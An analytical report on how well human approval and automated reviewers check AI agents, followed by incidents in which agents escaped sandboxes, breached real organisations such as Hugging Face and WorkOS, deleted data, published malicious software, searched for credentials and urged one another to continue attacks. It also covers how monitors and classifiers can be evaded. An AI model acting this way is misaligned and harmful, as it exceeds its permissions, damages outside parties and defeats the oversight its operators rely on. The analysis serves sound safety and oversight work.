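Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, so the people with access to the most dangerous channels may not be the most careful.

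*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the approval request was uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. Even a careful reader can struggle to spot the danger in an uninformative request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

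Many users also set their agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

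### Requests in plain language

People do considerably better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Seven of them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

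Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Most allowed the assistant to make a harmless phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked about two-thirds of the other six.

This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. A $25 charge for a lounge pass is easy to understand, whereas a shell command may be hard to interpret. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, which may have kept people alert, and nobody had to answer 50 requests. An unwanted lounge pass is also much less serious than a dangerous command, so some participants may have understood the request and not minded. The office employee who sees a payee and an amount is probably more like Yan's participants than Anthropic's testers.

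Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of approval requests. In one group, an AI model allowed some actions automatically and sent the rest to the participant. It sent participants all seven actions they had not asked for, but they still approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer can therefore identify the right actions but still achieve little if it leaves the decision to a person.

In the other group, participants set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. A "never" rule is a fixed limit like the firm's €2,000 cap, but an "ask" rule stops an action only if the person refuses it. Yan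 had recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the study had no real consequences, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Participants in all three groups said they felt very much in control. That feeling is evidently a poor guide to how much an approval system blocks.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic takes both changes as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but often by watching it and interrupting instead of approving each action.

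That may be true, but most interruptions seem to be about the quality of the work. Anthropic reports that users most often interrupt to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent is slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database may take less than a second.

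Anthropic also studied nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, the service through which other companies build agents on its models. It had Claude judge each call from the surrounding context:

- 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

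The figures for safeguards and human involvement are weak evidence of how often a person approves an action. A person can count as involved just by taking part in the conversation. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, it also found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement when there was none, so the company treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. Anthropic can't see reviews that its customers do later in their own systems, so the data may miss some oversight.

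Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the hardest tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. This is worrying if the most capable agents get the longest and most complex work, because people will then check a smaller share of what those agents do.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The experiment with coding commands supports the conclusion, but Yan's results don't, since requiring approval of every action blocked more overreach than the other two methods.

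### How many of 100 dangerous commands get through

At the testers' average rate, about 86 of 100 dangerous commands would pass. At the rate after 50 requests, 95 would.

Agents would make far fewer requests if they asked for approval only before irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent would ask eight times in 1,000 actions. Approval fatigue would then hardly matter, but software would have to recognise irreversible actions, and any it missed would go ahead without approval.

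Asking users to approve only plans would suit how people already use coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. However, many dangerous actions never appear in a plan. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and started searching the computer for other credentials. The user could have approved a sensible plan beforehand without any hint that this would happen.

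The table compares these arrangements. The 80% and 50% in the second column are invented, but the refusal rates come from the studies above.

| What needs approval | Dangerous commands that trigger a request | Requests refused | Commands that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, average tester | 100% | 13.6% | 86 |
| Every action, after 50 requests | 100% | 5% | 95 |
| Plans only | 50% | 39% | about 80 |
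| Irreversible actions, attention as early in a session | 80% | 17% | 86 |
| Irreversible actions, described as clearly as in Yan's study | 80% | 60% | 52 |

The row for plans is probably too optimistic, because it uses the overall rejection rate as the rate at which people notice danger. The two rows for irreversible actions are more informative. If people are only as attentive as the testers were at the start of a session, asking less often is no better than asking about everything. The number falls to 52 only if people also understand the requests much better. Fewer requests might allow this by leaving more time to explain each one, but nobody has tested this with dangerous commands.

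A refusal protects much less if the agent can try again. If a person has an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each dangerous request, an agent that makes two different requests has a 98% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Letting another model decide

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewer is a classifier that runs on another Claude model, which was Sonnet 4.6 in the version described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that only read files, or that edit files inside the project, skip review. Every other action gets a fast check, which either allows it or sends it to a slower check in which the model reasons about the request.

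The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. A person reading an approval request often sees the agent's own account of what it is doing, and may be easier to persuade for that reason.

In an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so its high detection rate doesn't come from blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

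OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent Codex. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's internal agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test on artificial cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that their reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted.

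Evidence from real use is weaker than evidence from these tests. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, the percentages would differ even if the agents did equal damage.

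Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to take over its agents with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with automated review switched on. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without review, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to such attacks.

An automated reviewer is a human check only in a limited sense. People write its rules and decide the cases it refers to them, but they don't see most actions before they happen. In OpenAI's sample, three actions in 10,000 reached a person. The reviewer is more like a permission enforced by software, except that a model has to interpret the rule each time and can get it wrong.

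An automated reviewer may also fail in the same situations as the agent it supervises, because companies often build both from closely related models. An inattentive person misses dangerous commands roughly at random, but an agent that finds a weakness in a classifier may be able to exploit it repeatedly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer can't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could word a harmful request to look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. A person might miss the same things, so this is more a reason to combine different safeguards than to go back to having people approve every command.

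Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier had an independent 89% chance of blocking each dangerous request, an agent making only such requests would have about a 30% chance of getting one through before the third block. After that, a person decides, and might look more closely because of the earlier blocks. However, Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had passed on to them.

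Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This seems sensible if approval requests are rare and the person can judge them. For example, an employee who approves one payment a day can probably judge each one.

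## Tests and incidents in which agents acted outside their permissions

An approval step can only stop actions that are submitted for approval. In most of the incidents that companies have disclosed since 2025, the agent could cause the damage without asking anyone.

In some incidents, agents did harm through channels their owners had given them. In others, agents used a channel that somebody had left open by mistake, which shows how carefully people configure their systems. A few agents overcame a barrier built to stop them, and those incidents are evidence about how much a carefully configured system can prevent.

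### Harm through channels the agent already had

The deleted database that Stix and colleagues cite belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and later recovered the data. The unrequested purchase came in February 2025, when Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery.

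In both cases, there was no barrier between the agent and the action. Switching the agent off afterwards would not have helped, because the harm was complete after one step. The deletion could be undone, which is what helped Lemkin.

### Channels left open by mistake

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

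All three cases began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, left the model with internet access, although it was told in the instructions that it had none.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted some records.
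- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its live database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these breaches dated from April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, a day after it began the review, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches. In the Mythos 5 case, the public registry where the model had put its software automatically removed it within about an hour, which limited the incident. The run ended only when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another attempt.

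Mythos 5 tried to obtain funds and failed, but it opened an email account and an account at the registry. This resembles the results of AISI's replication tests, where models did better with online services than with the ordinary financial system.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January and the July search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The January breach had been in the company's own records for about seven months before the company discovered it.

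BTW Media warns against dividing the three incidents by the 141,006 runs reviewed and concluding that such breaches are extremely rare, because the runs differed in model, date, configuration and opportunity. Most of the runs may have had no open connection, and Anthropic hasn't published how many had one. If only 600 did, for example, the six runs involved in the incidents would make up 1% of the runs in which a breach was possible, compared with 0.004% of all the runs reviewed.

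Other companies have had similar accidents. An article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website reports that a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's environment. OpenAI has also disclosed an outside test in which a misconfiguration gave its models access to the public internet.

### Whether the open connection explains the attack

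Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, calls the Anthropic case "a clear design fault" in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. He argues that models can interact with the outside world only if people have given them the access or tools. In July, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told to attack, and their written reasoning described the targets as simulated.

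By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

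The researchers also restarted the run from earlier points with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real but didn't significantly change what it did. When told explicitly that it had reached a live public system, the model never published the malicious software by its original route, but in 22% of these continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

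A reminder of which systems were in scope lost much of its effect within three turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. This is a serious weakness in any permission that exists only as text in the input. An owner who writes "pay known suppliers only" at the start of a long job can't assume that the instruction will have the same effect several hours later. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

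Anthropic did the same kind of experiment with the internal research model, restarting the run in which it had decided to stop its attack. The model continued the attack in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop looks less reassuring.

These breaches therefore required an open connection, but that doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which supports Moore's view. But the models had evidence that they might be harming real organisations, and in most runs they continued.

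### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. The agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and, on 26 May, first reached the internet without permission.

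An internal OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team removed the access it knew about. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

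We would expect this from the earlier calculation about multiple routes. OpenAI closed the route it had found but kept the system running, so the agents could look for another. If it had stopped the runs in response to the May activity, it would probably have prevented the July attack.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Over the following days they reached dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

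The known harm was much smaller than this access might suggest. According to Rapid7, Hugging Face found that nobody had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data, although some of its agents copied private test material into a public dataset. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for test answers, but the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

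Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before knowing its source and reported it to law enforcement, according to Gold's *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

It is less clear who ended the attack. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them. If the dates are right, the attack ended six days before OpenAI began stopping its test runs. Hugging Face's defenders may have shut the agents out, or the agents may have turned to OpenAI's own network.

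The agents had a strong incentive to look outside the sandbox, because many of their tasks may have had no solution inside it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A barrier that holds while an agent has something useful to do may therefore not hold when the agent is stuck.

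Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left without taking part. Others objected to particular steps. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Neither agent had the authority to give that permission.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI announced stronger controls on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot run by another company. It was supposed to answer a search question using a stored copy of the web. When it didn't find the answer there, it tested the connection by asking the chatbot about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

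The agent did no reported damage. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

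OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this, but that didn't lead to a prompt shutdown. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access. It also paused training and other tool-based use of its most capable models until it had tested the fix.

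*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes from this case that the August improvements weren't enough. That seems right for the network restrictions, but the monitoring had become much better. The company noticed this episode in minutes, while in the summer it had needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

An incident with an OpenAI model that worked on long tasks suggests that such barriers can stop one model but not its successor. The model had improved a training method and had instructions to report its results only on the company's internal chat. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions and posted the results in a public code repository. Earlier models had failed to get past the same restrictions and had given up on that part of the task.

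### Medicare, US government sites and WorkOS

Kahn reports that, besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet, including several cyberattacks. Some agents also leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Until the September case, all the activity OpenAI had disclosed took place on or before 20 July.

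In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had earlier in the year disrupted an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Hindustan Times reports that the company also confirmed that models had accessed information from US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These disclosures came at least two months after the events. The delay is especially troubling for the Medicare portal because disrupting a public service can affect people who have never used an AI system.

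The research firm Transluce AI said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The allegation remains unconfirmed, and OpenAI hadn't responded to Kahn's questions about it when his article appeared.

In the autumn, an agent outside the large AI companies caused a similar incident. WorkOS, which sells login and security tools to software developers, found that somebody had copied customer records from one of its internal sales tools. A security researcher then came forward and said that an agent they had been testing had escaped its sandbox. The agent used ARTEX, a framework for automated security testing. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) draws on the company's security bulletin of 6 November.

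The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. That day, after the copying finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS took the tool off the internet. The exposed data included business contacts, summaries of sales calls and support conversations. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and given it to nobody else.

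The agent's sandbox and WorkOS's security failed separately. Nobody has publicly explained how the agent left its sandbox, so it may have overcome a barrier or found one missing. WorkOS made ordinary security mistakes. It left an internal tool open to the internet, protected it with a predictable credential, and set no limit on how fast anyone could copy records. WorkOS believes that normal controls would have prevented or reduced the damage.

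An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs, which confirms that the agent took the data. The claim that it did so by accident is based on the researcher's account.

### What AISI counted

Most of these incidents were discovered when somebody searched old records or a victim complained. AISI instead tested how often models would act outside their instructions. The percentages in its two published results measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

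In the first set, which AISI reported on 4 August 2026, the models had live internet access and no safeguards. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* points out that AISI gave the models this access on purpose, which was not the case in Anthropic's breaches. The models, which included Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

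That refusal is a single case, but unlike the persuasion experiments, it involved a dangerous request and a person with the skill to judge it.

The second set of tests was entirely simulated, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

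The 8.2% rate (10 of 122 runs) can't be directly compared with Astra's 29.2%. The 8.2% pools different models and counts any run with at least one unsanctioned action, while the 29.2% counts completed attacks by one model. The tasks also gave agents different opportunities to act outside their permissions. For the same reasons, the similar figures of 8.2% and 6.3% don't confirm each other.

Tests in simulated environments are also hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a simulated target might attack it but leave a real one alone. Anthropic found that its newer models took harmful actions in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also said that real systems were simulated, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation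 is poor evidence that its behaviour is safe.

The two models in the simulated test can be compared with each other more easily, provided they had the same tasks and resources. Even then, a completed attack requires both an attempt and enough skill to finish it:

$$P(\text{completed attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, success rates of 97% for Astra and 21% for Sol would produce their respective figures. Astra would be more skilled but no more likely to try to leave the exercise. If both were equally skilled, the whole difference would come from how often each one tried. Completion rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The distinction hardly matters to someone whose systems are under attack, but it affects whether a developer should concentrate on training or on containment.

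### Minutes to notice, hours to stop

| Incident | Who noticed | Time to notice | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four breaches | Anthropic, searching old records | Up to about 7 months | The runs had ended before anyone noticed |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July |
| Training run of 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Within 15 minutes | Somebody stopped the run by hand about 2.5 hours later |
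| WorkOS | A WorkOS employee | 5 days | WorkOS took the tool off the internet |

The times for Hugging Face and WorkOS start at the first access to the victim's systems. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access in May.

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run, which lasted somewhere between 10 and 34 hours, so it averaged between 55 and 188 actions an hour. At that pace, an agent would take between about 140 and 470 actions in the two and a half hours before somebody stopped it. If 700 agents each took 100 actions an hour, they would take 175,000 in the same time. Most would be harmless, but a single action deleted the database.

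After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. If the September alert was in this group, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows. Detection had become fast enough that deciding to act was the slowest step.

An automatic stop would remove that delay, and OpenAI says it is working towards one for severe cases, but false alarms would also stop harmless runs. If a monitor checked 10,000 runs a day, one of them dangerous, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would interrupt about 100 harmless runs for every dangerous one. A company might accept this for short tests but would be tempted to loosen the rule for a training run that costs millions of dollars. After many false alarms, reviewers also come to expect the next alert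 to be false, much as happens with repeated approval requests.

### Failing barriers or ordinary mistakes

One reading of these events is that barriers already fail against current systems. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing at Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". The agents escaped from a sandbox that its owner had tested, then escaped again after a repair, and in September another agent got past the strengthened controls. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain them and more expertise than most companies that use agents. If its barriers failed twice in three months, a small firm should not expect its own to hold against a similar model trying to escape.

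Others see the incidents mainly as configuration errors. Anthropic's four breaches, Meta's incident and OpenAI's outside test all involved internet access that somebody had left open, and WorkOS had left its own tool exposed. Outsiders also limited the damage in several cases. Hugging Face detected its intruders, the software registry removed the malicious package, and the open-source maintainer refused the code. People who hold this view conclude that security practice needs to improve, and that existing practice already works fairly well where it is applied.

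Configuration errors explain most of the cases that companies have described individually. They may not explain most cases overall, because OpenAI's dozens of other incidents could change the count. The list also omits breaches that nobody has found. Two of the victims in Anthropic's cases learned of the attacks only when Anthropic told them, so the defenders' record looks better than it would if undiscovered breaches were included.

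Ordinary mistakes can also happen again. Companies have made them for as long as they have had networks, and an agent can try thousands of possible targets in one session. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 before it broke into one. Such searches make it much easier to find weaknesses that went unnoticed for years because few attackers had the patience to look for them.

A better reason to doubt that deployed agents would behave this way is that most of the models were taking tests that told them to attack something, and they lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that putting a model in the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Anthropic estimates that one model's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three breaches it studied in depth, and that the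 automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two.

The companies made these estimates themselves, after they knew what to look for. One of Anthropic's other monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The reviewer in Claude Code avoids this problem because it isn't shown the agent's explanations. A developer's safeguards also don't help if an agent runs without them, as the one that reached WorkOS may have done.

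None of the incidents comes close to the outcomes that RAND studied. The incidents all appear to be deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since no published estimate puts the losses near $1.4 billion and people regained control each time. None would count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover nearly every incident, because its definition includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.
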